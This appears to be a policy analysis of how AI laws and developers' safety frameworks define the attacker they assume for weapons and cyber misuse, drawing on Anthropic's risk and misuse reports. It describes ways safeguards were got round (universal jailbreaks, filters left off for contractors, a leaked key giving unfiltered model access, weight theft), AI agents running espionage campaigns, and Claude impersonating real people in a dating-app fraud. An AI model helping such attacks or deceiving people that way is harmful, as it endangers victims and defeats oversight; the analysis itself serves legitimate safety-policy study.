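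Executive Order 14110 described a weaker attacker, but only for weapons. The order's definition of a dual-use model, as quoted by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, included as an example a model that could pose a serious risk by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to weapons. A model that helped only specialists would not have matched this example, but it might still have met the definition, because the order introduced its examples with "such as". The next example, "powerful offensive cyber operations", did not mention non-experts. The order may reflect a belief that expertise is the main barrier to biological weapons, but it did not specify which attackers developers should consider for cyber operations.

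President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. A later one, Executive Order 14409 of 2026, sets up voluntary federal review of advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Marotta's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* describes the order's designation of a "covered frontier model" as classified. If the government assumes a particular attacker when it designates models, the public may have no way to find out.

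The EU code covers attackers in the most detail. Its safety and security chapter is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For both weapons and cyberattacks, the chapter covers models that significantly lower the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increase the harm they can do. The first category applies most naturally to novices, and the second to experts, groups and states. A developer following the code therefore can't dismiss a risk just because its model helps only beginners or only specialists. The code also doesn't exclude cyberattacks that a person directs.

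The code also expects developers to build risk scenarios and to consider how many malicious actors exist, how capable they are and what motivates them. Developers testing a model should be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the actors in the scenario would be. To protect a model's weights, they must specify which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. This is close to the method used for nuclear plants, except that each developer writes its own description of the attacker. The code has no casualty or dollar threshold, and developers set their own limits for acceptable risk, so two developers could follow it faithfully and reach different conclusions about the same model.

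NIST's draft guidance is similar but has no legal force. It recommends that developers describe who might misuse a model and how, which would fill most of the gap in SB 53. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks, but it doesn't require them to adopt NIST's draft.

### One scenario with four attackers

Suppose a developer is about to release the model from the opening example and considers four attackers, each of whom wants to start an outbreak that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. In the table, each part of the definition has a single column for both SB 53 and RAISE because their wording is the same.

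| Attacker | SB 53 and RAISE: is the help "expert-level"? | SB 53 and RAISE: is the risk "foreseeable and material"? | Does the EU code cover the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice working at home | Yes, if the phrase describes the advice. Probably not, if the novice must perform like an expert | No answer. Many people fit the description, but each has a tiny chance | Yes, if the model significantly lowers the barriers. No figure for "significantly" |
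| Microbiologist working alone | Yes, if it describes the advice or its use to experts. No, if it means turning novices into experts | No answer. Fewer people, each with a better chance | Yes, if it significantly lowers the barriers or increases the harm. No figure |
| Sect with two microbiologists | Same as for the lone microbiologist | Foreseeable, given Aum's history. No answer on how much help is material | Same as for the lone microbiologist |
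| Foreign state program | Same as for the lone microbiologist | Probably not, if its own specialists would find the same faults. No answer if the model saves it a year | Probably only if the model significantly increases the harm. No answer on saved time |

The state program in the table is foreign because SB 53 and RAISE let developers leave risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government" out of their assessments. Neither law singles out any other possible user.

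If "expert-level" describes the quality of the advice, the answer in the first column is yes for all four attackers, and the disagreement is about the second column, where the laws offer almost no guidance. As in the example at the beginning, an assessor who thinks only of the novice could reasonably call the risk immaterial, while a colleague who thinks of the sect could cite the same statute and reasonably disagree.

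Whether the California and New York laws cover a cyberattack would depend much more on how the attacker used the model. They would probably cover an attack by a novice who left everything to the model, but probably not one by a state team that supervised it closely. The EU code would cover both if the attack was serious enough and the model contributed significantly.

### Who will choose the attacker

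Legislators could settle these questions by describing the attackers that developers must assume. One objection is that any description would soon be out of date. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency-based laws because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good reason to keep a list of attackers out of a statute, especially when an amateur can run attacks that required a professional a year earlier. It is a weaker reason to keep an agency from maintaining the list. The NRC has revised its assumed attacker several times, although its revision after September 11 showed how an industry can influence the result.

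California may be moving toward giving an agency that power. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. The resulting recommendations, which came out on November 18 and are not yet law, include baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and authority to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Naming an attacker is not among the main proposals in the announcement, but state testing standards would be an obvious place to do it.

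Congress could also replace the state definitions. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill in June 2026 that would block certain state AI laws for three years. The bill would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would go further by imposing a duty of care on developers and letting the federal government block unsafe models. It would also override state AI laws. A duty of care would raise the same problem as "foreseeable and material", because a court would have to decide which attackers a careful developer should have expected.

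Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies this requirement as the main difference from the California and New York laws. The auditors check whether a developer has complied with the law, including by following its own published framework. If a framework covers only novice attackers, the auditors could ask why, but the law does not require them to reject it for that reason.

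For now, developers choose which attacker to assume. SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses its thresholds for catastrophic risk, and then to comply with it. The framework doesn't have to specify an attacker. If a developer commits in its framework to testing its model against a specific attacker, failing to do so can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, but a commitment that leaves the attacker vague is much harder to violate.

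## The attackers named in AI developers' frameworks

SB 53 lets AI developers choose which attackers to assume in their safety frameworks. A framework describes which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, and often who would have to be using the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed one of its assumed attackers twice since 2025, and it publishes reports comparing its models with the resulting thresholds.

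Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known weapons. Anthropic has assumed this novice or near-novice attacker since at least May 2025. The higher threshold concerns more capable attackers, and Anthropic has changed it.

### From state programs to a missing specialist

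Anthropic introduced the higher threshold in March 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the attacker as a state program with moderate resources and its own experts. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and removed the word "state". The new wording, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), gives "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as an example of the attacker. Anthropic changed the threshold again on May 26, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, lists no further change to it.

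| In force | Assumed attacker | Help that counts | Harm that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 to February 2026 | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | Substantial uplift, such as designing new weapons, speeding up existing work or removing technical barriers | Not specified |
| February to May 2026 | Attackers such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams | Significant help in making or obtaining a new weapon and using it | Far beyond COVID-19 |
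| From May 2026 | A well-resourced team that would otherwise need a world-leading specialist | Replacing that specialist, from design to use | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of changes to its framework but explains little there about the attacker. It calls the February version a comprehensive rewrite and doesn't mention the switch from states to teams. It says it changed the wording in May to "better track the threat model of concern".

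The footnotes to version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework describe the attacker in more detail. The team might have millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top international programs, but it lacks a type of specialist of whom there are perhaps only hundreds in the world. Anthropic's assumed attacker therefore has less money than Aum Shinrikyo had but is better educated.

Version 3.4 also uses a fixed baseline. The test is whether the team would need the specialist in a world where the best available AI models dated from 2023. With a fixed baseline, uplift that builds up over several models also counts.

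The May change, often described as a weakening, made the threshold easier to cross in one way and harder in another. It lowered the harm required from far beyond that of COVID-19 to about the same level, but it also narrowed the kind of help that counts. Suppose a model can cut a state program's work from five years to two but can't replace the specialist who leads it. That model might have crossed the threshold under the 2025 wording, which explicitly covered "substantially accelerating existing processes", but it would not under the current wording.

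The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts a team that lacks a specialist as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A team might have the specialist but lack something else, such as people who can do the routine work fast enough.

Anthropic changed the threshold two weeks before it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. It concluded that the related Mythos 5 did not cross the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, which is very close to the "significantly help" of the earlier wording.

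Mythos 5 would not necessarily have crossed the earlier threshold, which also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19. But "below the threshold" meant something different in February than in June, so the two findings don't show that the risk stayed the same. thezvi argues that developers should honor a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, and that they should need very good evidence to relax one when a new model is about to cross it. This is a sensible rule for any framework, because a developer that can redefine the attacker just before a release can choose an attacker whom its model doesn't help enough to cross the threshold.

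Outsiders have limited ways to check these judgments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the risk reports that Anthropic began publishing under the new policy, but notes that they still rely largely on the company's self-reporting.

### How Anthropic judged the two attackers

The first of these reports, the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model.

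| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Moderately resourced attackers, including expert-backed teams |
| Did the model reach the threshold? | Possibly | No |
| Main reason for the rating | Safeguards | Limits of the model |
| Risk rating | "Very low but not negligible" | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

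Anthropic rated the risk from the weaker attacker lower, even though its model might already have reached the threshold for that risk, because it had built safeguards against that attacker. Filters called classifiers check questions and answers and block those that would help someone make a known weapon. Anthropic had not extended the filters to every use that might help a team design a new weapon, partly because that could obstruct useful medical and biological research. For the stronger attacker, it relied on the model not being capable enough to help, and that argument gets weaker with each new model.

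The evidence about weaker attackers included a trial in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Plans made with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by plans made with only the internet. Anthropic had set 2.8 times, or a score of 70%, as the level that would call for stronger safeguards. The margin of error on the 63% was 13 points, so the trial could not show that the model was below that level. Every participant made critical mistakes, but Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out the need for them.

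Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6. Any model at least as capable as Opus 4 gets the stronger safeguards automatically, so a new trial would not have changed the decision. Skipping the trial was a reasonable way to save money, but it left Anthropic with an old estimate of how much a novice could gain by getting around the safeguards.

In one test for the stronger attacker, PhD-level experts tried to write a protocol for a difficult virology task with the model's help. They made an average of 5.6 critical errors. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average of 1.8 or more would count as evidence that the model was below the threshold. In another test, experts questioned the model about new weapons and found that it made research faster and broader but did not reliably produce original ideas. These are better tests of a capable attacker than a trial with novices. But the assumed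 attacker is a funded team with months or years to find and correct its mistakes, and counting errors in a written protocol can't show how many would remain after that.

Anthropic described the stronger attackers as "moderately well-resourced programs" and cited a US State Department report on arms control as evidence that secret weapons programs exist. The new policy had dropped the word "state", but this evidence is about governments, which were still the main reason to think that anyone fitted the description.

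### How the attacker shapes the safeguards

The assumed attacker affected the filters' design as well as the ratings. Anthropic expects a novice to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore worries most about "universal jailbreaks", tricks that get past the filters on almost any question in a field without making the answers worse. A trick that works only once concerns it less because the novice would soon be stuck again.

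A skilled attacker may need much less. thezvi points out that someone stuck on a single problem might get substantial help from one conversation. One good answer could be enough for the microbiologists in the opening example, who would also know how to ask about their problem without mentioning a weapon. Anthropic said in February that it would be less confident in its safeguards if short conversations turned out to matter, but it discussed this possibility only for non-experts.

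Anthropic's February argument also assumed that the filters would run on attackers' conversations. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) corrected this, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations with contractors hired to help train and test Claude. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Outside companies had vetted them, and many of those companies had no screening that could have stopped even the attackers in the lower threshold. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have found a job with one of these companies.

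Anthropic then used another Claude model to search the conversations. It marked 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still raised its rating for February from "very low" to "low", partly because there might be similar gaps it doesn't know about.

This gap mattered most for the weakest attackers. A novice with no skill at tricking a model could have avoided the filters by applying for a job. The usual measures of an attacker, such as education, money or staff, would not have predicted who could do this.

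### Ten attackers in the arithmetic

In August Anthropic also roughly estimated the risk from new weapons. According to thezvi, it gave each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing a weapon much worse than COVID-19. It put the chance that someone would then use the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade.

Multiplying the low ends gives a risk of 1 in 200,000 per decade from one attacker, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. But thezvi reports a total risk of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends of that range are exactly ten times as high, so the total seems to be for about ten attackers.

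Ten attackers is a plausible number if only governments can attempt such a project. It would be too low if a model made the project feasible for private teams, which a model that can replace a scarce specialist might do. With fifty attackers and the same odds for each, the high estimate would rise from 2% to almost 10% per decade.

thezvi asks how many attackers there are and also disputes the odds. A government that believed it could succeed would be more likely to try, so the chance of an attempt should rise with the chance of success. Anthropic's figures can't capture this if it holds one factor fixed while a better model raises the other. The same problem affected the fixed probabilities in the DHS assessment.

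### A larger catastrophe than California's

Anthropic's ratings use a different definition of catastrophic risk from the one in SB 53. In Anthropic's policy, the term generally means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. Anthropic explicitly declines to use any legal definition in the policy and addresses California's in a separate compliance framework. A "very low" risk rating in the February report therefore doesn't mean that the risk of an attack that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people is very low.

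The difference affects which weapons and attackers deserve attention. In February Anthropic prioritized biological weapons that could cause a pandemic over chemical ones. It reasoned that reaching a catastrophic level with chemical weapons would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities time to notice. This argument is good if a catastrophe means something on the scale of COVID-19, but it fails at a threshold of 50, which a single attack on the Tokyo subway probably crossed.

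A compliance assessment that copied its attackers from the main policy would therefore cover a novice who might start a pandemic and a well-funded team that wants a new weapon, but it could overlook an organized group with a few competent chemists and a known nerve agent. Only this kind of non-state attacker has plausibly crossed California's threshold with a chemical or biological weapon.

### What other developers assume

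OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and xAI have also published frameworks. The table compares the attackers named in these frameworks with those in Anthropic's. Developers revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version. OpenAI revised its safety rules in autumn 2026, but its row shows the earlier wording.

| Developer | Weapons attacker | Cyber attacker | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
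| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; a well-resourced team without a leading specialist | No cyber threshold | Global catastrophe; for new weapons, comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; at the top level, experts | None; the levels describe what the model can do | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
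| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Attackers with low to medium resources | None | "Severe", with no figure |
| Meta, February 2025 | People with low or moderate skill for known weapons; highly skilled people for new ones | None for break-ins; the levels describe outcomes | "Catastrophic", with no figure |
| Amazon, February 2025 | A person without expertise in the subject | A moderately skilled person, such as one with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking | No figure |
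| xAI, August 2025 | "Bad actors" | "Bad actors" | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage |

Most of these developers assume a weak attacker for known weapons, and three add a stronger one for new weapons. But Google DeepMind describes its attacker by resources, while OpenAI and Amazon describe theirs by knowledge. A radicalized microbiologist with $1,000 has few resources but a lot of knowledge, and so would fit Google DeepMind's description but not Amazon's.

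The threshold for harm also varies widely. If the Tokyo subway attack killed or severely poisoned 66 people, it would count under SB 53 but fall below xAI's casualty figure and far below OpenAI's. xAI is the most specific about the size of the attack but among the least specific about the attacker, so a tester applying its figure still has to decide whether to recruit students or specialists.

Developers also measure uplift from different baselines. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic uses the AI models of 2023 for its higher threshold, and Amazon uses whatever else is publicly available. Suppose a new model triples a novice's chance of success compared with the tools of 2021, but raises it by only a tenth compared with other current models. OpenAI could find meaningful uplift and Amazon almost none, even though both assumed a novice and measured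 correctly.

Leaving the attacker out of a cyber threshold is easier to justify than it would have been two years ago, because models can now take over a company network by themselves and it makes sense to ask what the model can do. Amazon's threshold, which names a moderately skilled person, may already assume more skill than an attacker needs. But a threshold that names no attacker also leaves out patience, money and intent, in which attackers still differ.

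thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic's risk report leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats. Anthropic's reason seems to be that they are not catastrophic enough by its own definition. That may be right for a threat to civilization, but hackers have caused losses above $1 billion several times. Under California's definition, cyberattacks are the misuse with the most precedents, at least where nobody supervises the model.

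Zhang surveyed twelve developers' policies as they stood in April 2026 and found the same unevenness, including some policies with no attacker. The technical report that applies the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is more detailed. It covers several types of attacker separately, which makes it possible to conclude that a model is dangerous in the hands of one type but not another. That conclusion isn't possible under a framework with a single unnamed attacker.

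### Whether to start with novices

Developers who begin with novices usually do so because novices are numerous and a model might give them an ability they completely lack. In 2025 Anthropic justified its lower threshold by arguing that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage. According to thezvi's account of the August report, Anthropic also assumes that well-resourced attackers can already make known weapons and so have little to gain.

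An earlier essay by Anthropic explains how a model might help where the internet does not. Online information is contradictory and can't respond when someone gets stuck. A good enough model could pick out what is reliable and supply practical knowledge that is otherwise hard to get. Brent and McKelvey go further, doubting that a lack of hands-on experience protects anyone. Righetti's focus on lone attackers rests on similar reasoning.

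The opposing argument is that skilled attackers are more likely to succeed in using AI's help to cause harm, because they may need only one correction. A novice may understand every answer and still fail in the laboratory. Hersman and Nelson's complaint that states and terrorist groups are neglected fits this view, as does Chan and colleagues' point that even modest gains for states could matter more.

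thezvi's objection is about logic. If "well-resourced" means "able to make the weapon already", then it is true by definition that a model doesn't give such attackers a new ability. But it could still make the work much easier, and an easier project is one that more governments and groups might start.

Righetti's figures help show where the disagreement lies. In the scenario described earlier, a future model raises the share of people able to do the laboratory work by 10 percentage points among 20 million science and engineering graduates, and by 20 points among 150,000 PhDs. That adds 2 million capable graduates but only 30,000 capable PhDs. If people in both groups are equally likely to want to attack, weaker attackers are the greater concern.

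If the model raises the graduates' share by only 0.1 percentage points, it adds 20,000 capable graduates, fewer than the 30,000 PhDs. The two groups contribute equally at a rise of 0.15 points. The case for starting with novices is therefore very strong if models help them even slightly in the laboratory, but it fails if models don't help them at all. The largest laboratory trial was far too small to detect a rise of 0.15 points, as any realistic trial would be.

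This calculation counts only individuals who could become capable, so it can't settle the question for either side. It leaves out state programs, which have institutions and facilities, and groups that could recruit one of the 30,000 PhDs.

It was still reasonable for developers to start with novices, because the same filters also hinder many skilled attackers, but that is a poor reason to consider only novices. Since May 2025, Anthropic has treated its most capable models as able to help novices. If its safeguards work as intended, a growing share of the remaining risk should come from people who know how to ask harmless-looking questions, and trials with novices can't measure that risk.

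### The person who misuses a model and the person who steals it

A framework also has to make assumptions about who might steal the model's weights. A thief can run the model without the developer's filters and retrain it not to refuse requests. The thief needs to be good at breaking into computer networks or work for the developer, but doesn't need to know any biology.

Anthropic's framework considers two very different attackers, the novice who might use a model to make a known weapon and the thief who might steal the model's weights. For models that might help such novices, Anthropic aimed in 2025 to protect the weights against attackers who don't work for a state. In May of that year, it excluded sophisticated insiders from this aim, as well as employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic explains in the changelog to version 3.4 that the danger it had in mind required many people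 to have access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak seemed more likely than theft to give them that access. It also thought that the employees able to steal the model were too few to change the risk much.

This argument works if the thief keeps the model, as a foreign intelligence service would if it stole the weights for its own use. But a single thief who publishes the weights gives them to thousands of novices, so the number of people who could steal a model is a poor guide to the number who could use it. In February Anthropic listed this possibility separately, as a theft by one attacker that helps another, and judged it unlikely. The thief would have to get past the company's security and then make the model widely available before Anthropic could shut it down.

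Theft of this kind may well be less likely than a jailbreak, but it would be harder to reverse. A developer can block a jailbreak after discovering it, but shutting down a website doesn't delete the copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. A fair comparison would multiply each event's probability by how long the access would last. If a jailbreak is ten times as likely but works for a month, while published weights remain useful for two years, theft contributes more than twice as much expected access.

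For new weapons, the thief and the weapons maker could work for the same government. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry respond to its higher threshold with security at roughly RAND's fourth level, which means being able to stop most operations by RAND's fourth level of attacker (OC4), with 100 people and up to $10 million each. But Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations alone. For that threshold, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, and in February it did not claim that the existing ones would stop state-backed attackers or sophisticated insiders.

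The attackers most likely to want help with a new weapon are therefore also the most likely to be able to steal the model. Anthropic noted in February that it had removed some dangerous material from Opus 4.6's training data, and that a sophisticated attacker with the weights could plausibly undo the effect by training the model further, so a test of the released model may underestimate what a state program could do with a stolen copy.

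Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a similar difference in the opposite direction. For its weapons threshold, it recommends security at about RAND's second level, which is meant to stop OC2 operations involving one person and up to $10,000. The framework's weapons attacker can have "medium" resources, so it may assume a misuser who has much more money than the thief this security is meant to stop and who could hire a better hacker.

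Some attackers don't need to jailbreak a model or steal its weights. Anthropic exempts certain trusted customers from its filters, including up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company. It also offers an unfiltered version to US government users with security clearances, and there could be very many of them. Vetting should exclude most novices and most known extremists, but it is less likely to exclude a respected scientist with a hidden grievance. The FBI concluded that such a person, an Army microbiologist, sent the anthrax letters.

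A smaller incident in 2026 shows that this sort of access can require little hacking. According to The Next Web, a few contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the biological filters. They did not need to trick the filters, and weight security would not have stopped them because they did not take the weights. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it the same day.

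## Who has misused AI models so far

Developers make assumptions in their frameworks about who might misuse a model. They also learn something about the people who actually do when they investigate and ban suspicious accounts. Anthropic published two large collections of this evidence in 2026. One covers hundreds of accounts involved in hacking. The other describes selected cases in detail, including some involving biology or conventional weapons.

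### 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' techniques, and gave the account a risk score from 0 to 100. They grouped the accounts by risk level (low, medium, high or critical), not by whether the user was a state, a gang or an individual.

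The score adds up ratings of the attacker, of Claude's contribution and of the actual or possible impact. In the formula that DHS officials defended, a zero for any factor makes the whole risk zero. Under Anthropic's method, a beginner with no harmful intent who accidentally produced a working self-spreading program would still get a substantial score. That makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate. But the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so none of the numbers in the yearly rate formula can come from it.

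Technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was an equally weak predictor.

Using Claude inside a victim's network was a better sign of high risk. About two-thirds of the accounts used it to prepare for attacks by developing malicious software. Only 54 used it to move between computers after breaking in, and their risk scores averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but Guru and colleagues also saw more people with low or moderate skill using Claude in live attacks.

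The study concludes that "orchestration" now separates high-risk attackers from the rest. Orchestration here means getting AI agents to carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human help. The evidence for this conclusion is much thinner than the evidence about skill. It comes mainly from one espionage campaign, which Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025 and which received the maximum score of 100. The attackers used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many, but these attackers had Claude run much of the operation. The MITRE catalog has no category for orchestration, so the study could not count how many other accounts did the same.

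The weak link between attackers' skill and their risk scores may also come partly from how the study defines risk. The score rises with Claude's contribution, so an attacker who leaves most of the work to Claude can score higher than an expert who needs little help to do the same damage. This definition is useful to a developer that wants to know what its model adds, but the weak link doesn't show that experts are no more dangerous than amateurs.

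### Spies, criminals and weapons developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The table lists some of them.

| Attacker | Closest type | Use of Claude | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | State program | Automating much of a spying campaign | Targeted more than 20 organizations; stole over 300,000 national identity records from one |
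| Chinese-speaking hackers, including two undergraduates | Organized group, possibly serving a state | Finding software flaws and targets | Targeted about 50 organizations; took student and citizen data |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal network | Organized group | Stealing data for extortion | Took over a terabyte of data from one company |
| French-speaking political hacker | Skilled individual | Attacking European parties, media and think tanks | Took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions |
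| Weapons cell in northern Yemen | Organized group; any state links unclear | Writing guidance software | Test-fired one rocket, apparently without success |
| Russian freelancers | Organized group | Writing software for a swarm of attack drones | Tested it in simulation and on real circuit boards |
| Chinese defense researcher | State program | Planning attacks on air defenses | Built 12 versions of the software, one with targets in Taiwan |

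Anthropic's cyber cases are better evidence that AI lets a few skilled people do the work of a large team than that it lets unskilled people do it. Anthropic concludes from them that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", but none of the hackers in the table is clearly a novice. One of the Chinese-speaking hackers had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking, and the French-speaking hacker had built a custom scanning tool. The cases show a few people attacking many targets, which Anthropic thinks would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier, so of Zhang's six attributes, the model most clearly replaces organizational capacity.

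An AI model can also supply knowledge that attackers lack. The ShinyHunters affiliates often gave Claude a general goal and let it work out the details of networks that they may not have understood. Zhang's imagined criminal group of five lacked the same knowledge.

Unlike the trials with volunteers, these cases involve real attackers but have no comparison group, so nobody can measure what the attackers would have achieved without Claude. Russian intelligence services, for example, were stealing government emails long before they had AI models.

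The weapons section of the report covers six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In two of them, people used Claude only to buy goods or gather information. The Yemeni cell had the largest ambitions. It was working on a guided rocket and on a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 kilometers, and it used Claude in place of human software engineers. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all.

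The cell already had hardware and some expertise, so it resembles the team in Anthropic's higher threshold. However, software engineers are much easier to find than the specialist that team lacks. The weapons also fall outside the usual definitions. For example, help with a conventional missile would not meet SB 53's weapons clause, even if the missile killed hundreds of people.

### Scientists whose intent is unknown

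The September report also describes five biological cases, three involving dangerous viruses and two involving toxins or venoms. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. Their research could contribute to vaccines, painkillers or weapons.

Anthropic was suspicious partly because of who employed or funded the scientists. One project was to take place at a military research institute, and several had state support. The users had also concealed where they were. That is weak evidence of bad intent, because Anthropic doesn't offer its models in their countries and they would have had to hide their location to use Claude for anything. One researcher also told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and viral proteins vague in official progress reports. That is harder to explain, but it could have an innocent reason, such as protecting unpublished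 work.

Claude gave some users more help than others. A researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but Anthropic's filters had restricted the work to the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In about an hour, another user got Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices from making known weapons, so they did not stop the grant application or most of the work on toxins.

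These scientists resemble the expert teams in Anthropic's higher threshold far more than the novice in its lower one. But novices may have tried to misuse the models without appearing in the report. Anthropic explains that people who openly state a harmful aim are often unsophisticated, and that it chose to report users whose purposes were harder to judge. That choice alone could explain why all five cases involve trained scientists.

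Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Because the search looked for state-supported researchers, it doesn't show how many lone extremists ask about the same subjects.

### How close the cases came to a threshold

Anthropic reports no deaths or injuries from any of these cases. The Yemeni cell perhaps came closest to being able to kill many people, but Anthropic has no evidence that it ever had a working weapon. The bird flu project was at a very early stage.

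The published sums of money are also far below the $1 billion threshold. One Russian-speaking criminal sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for data stolen from a single victim, which is at most 0.25% of the threshold. A Chinese company ran a network of dating apps on which Claude posed as real people and chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Losses would have reached $1 billion only if those users had lost an average of $40,000 each.

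Ransom demands can greatly understate the damage, as the attack on Change Healthcare showed, and Anthropic doesn't estimate what its cyber cases cost the victims. The ShinyHunters affiliates got into airline systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, and cleaning up after such a breach can be expensive. No known figure for these cases comes near the threshold, but that doesn't rule out that the actual damage in one of them did. The Binance theft did exceed $1 billion, but it happened after both of Anthropic's studies ended.

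Only one case of misuse in the September report involved Anthropic's more powerful Fable or Mythos models, and in that case a lab copied a model's abilities. The lack of a catastrophe among the reported cases is therefore weak evidence about what similar people could do with the strongest models of December 2026.

### Attackers whom companies miss

A company's misuse reports depend on whom it catches and which cases it publishes, so they can misrepresent who misuses its models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 novices and 200 experts misuse a model. The company catches half of the novices but only 5% of the experts, who are more careful. It then publishes every expert case it catches, because those are interesting, and 1% of the novice cases. Its reports would cover 10 experts and 4 novices, even though 80% of the people misusing the model were novices.

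| | Novices | Experts | Experts' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misusing the model | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| People the company catches | 400 | 10 | 2% |
| Published cases | 4 | 10 | 71% |

Experts seem to be rare among the banned users but the main problem in the published cases. The way cases were selected could have distorted Anthropic's two studies in both directions. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail to analyze, which probably favors heavy or careless users. Anthropic acknowledges that the September cases "aren't typical misuse" but are the most notable and novel it has found. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to publicize threats it had stopped, and it could not describe those it had missed.

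Counting accounts is also a poor way to count attackers, because one attacker can have several accounts or share an account with other attackers. The Russian drone developers had nine accounts, eight of which they used only for ordinary freelance work. The account behind the smallpox-related application belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

Each company also sees only what happens on its own models. The dating app company gave different jobs to models from different developers, so no single developer could see the whole fraud. Another reseller, which served virologists, used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. According to Anthropic, Microsoft reported in July 2026 on the method the Russian spies used to attack hotel guests. Anthropic could also see how the spies had used Claude. Outsiders would need several companies'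 records to reconstruct operations like these.

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't appear in any developer's records. The Chinese defense researcher used Claude but connected the air-defense software to a second model, which the researcher ran on an internal network. Anthropic would have no record of an attacker who used only a self-hosted model.

Attackers who use stolen access appear in a developer's records under someone else's name. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacking campaign that ran for a month entirely on stolen access keys.

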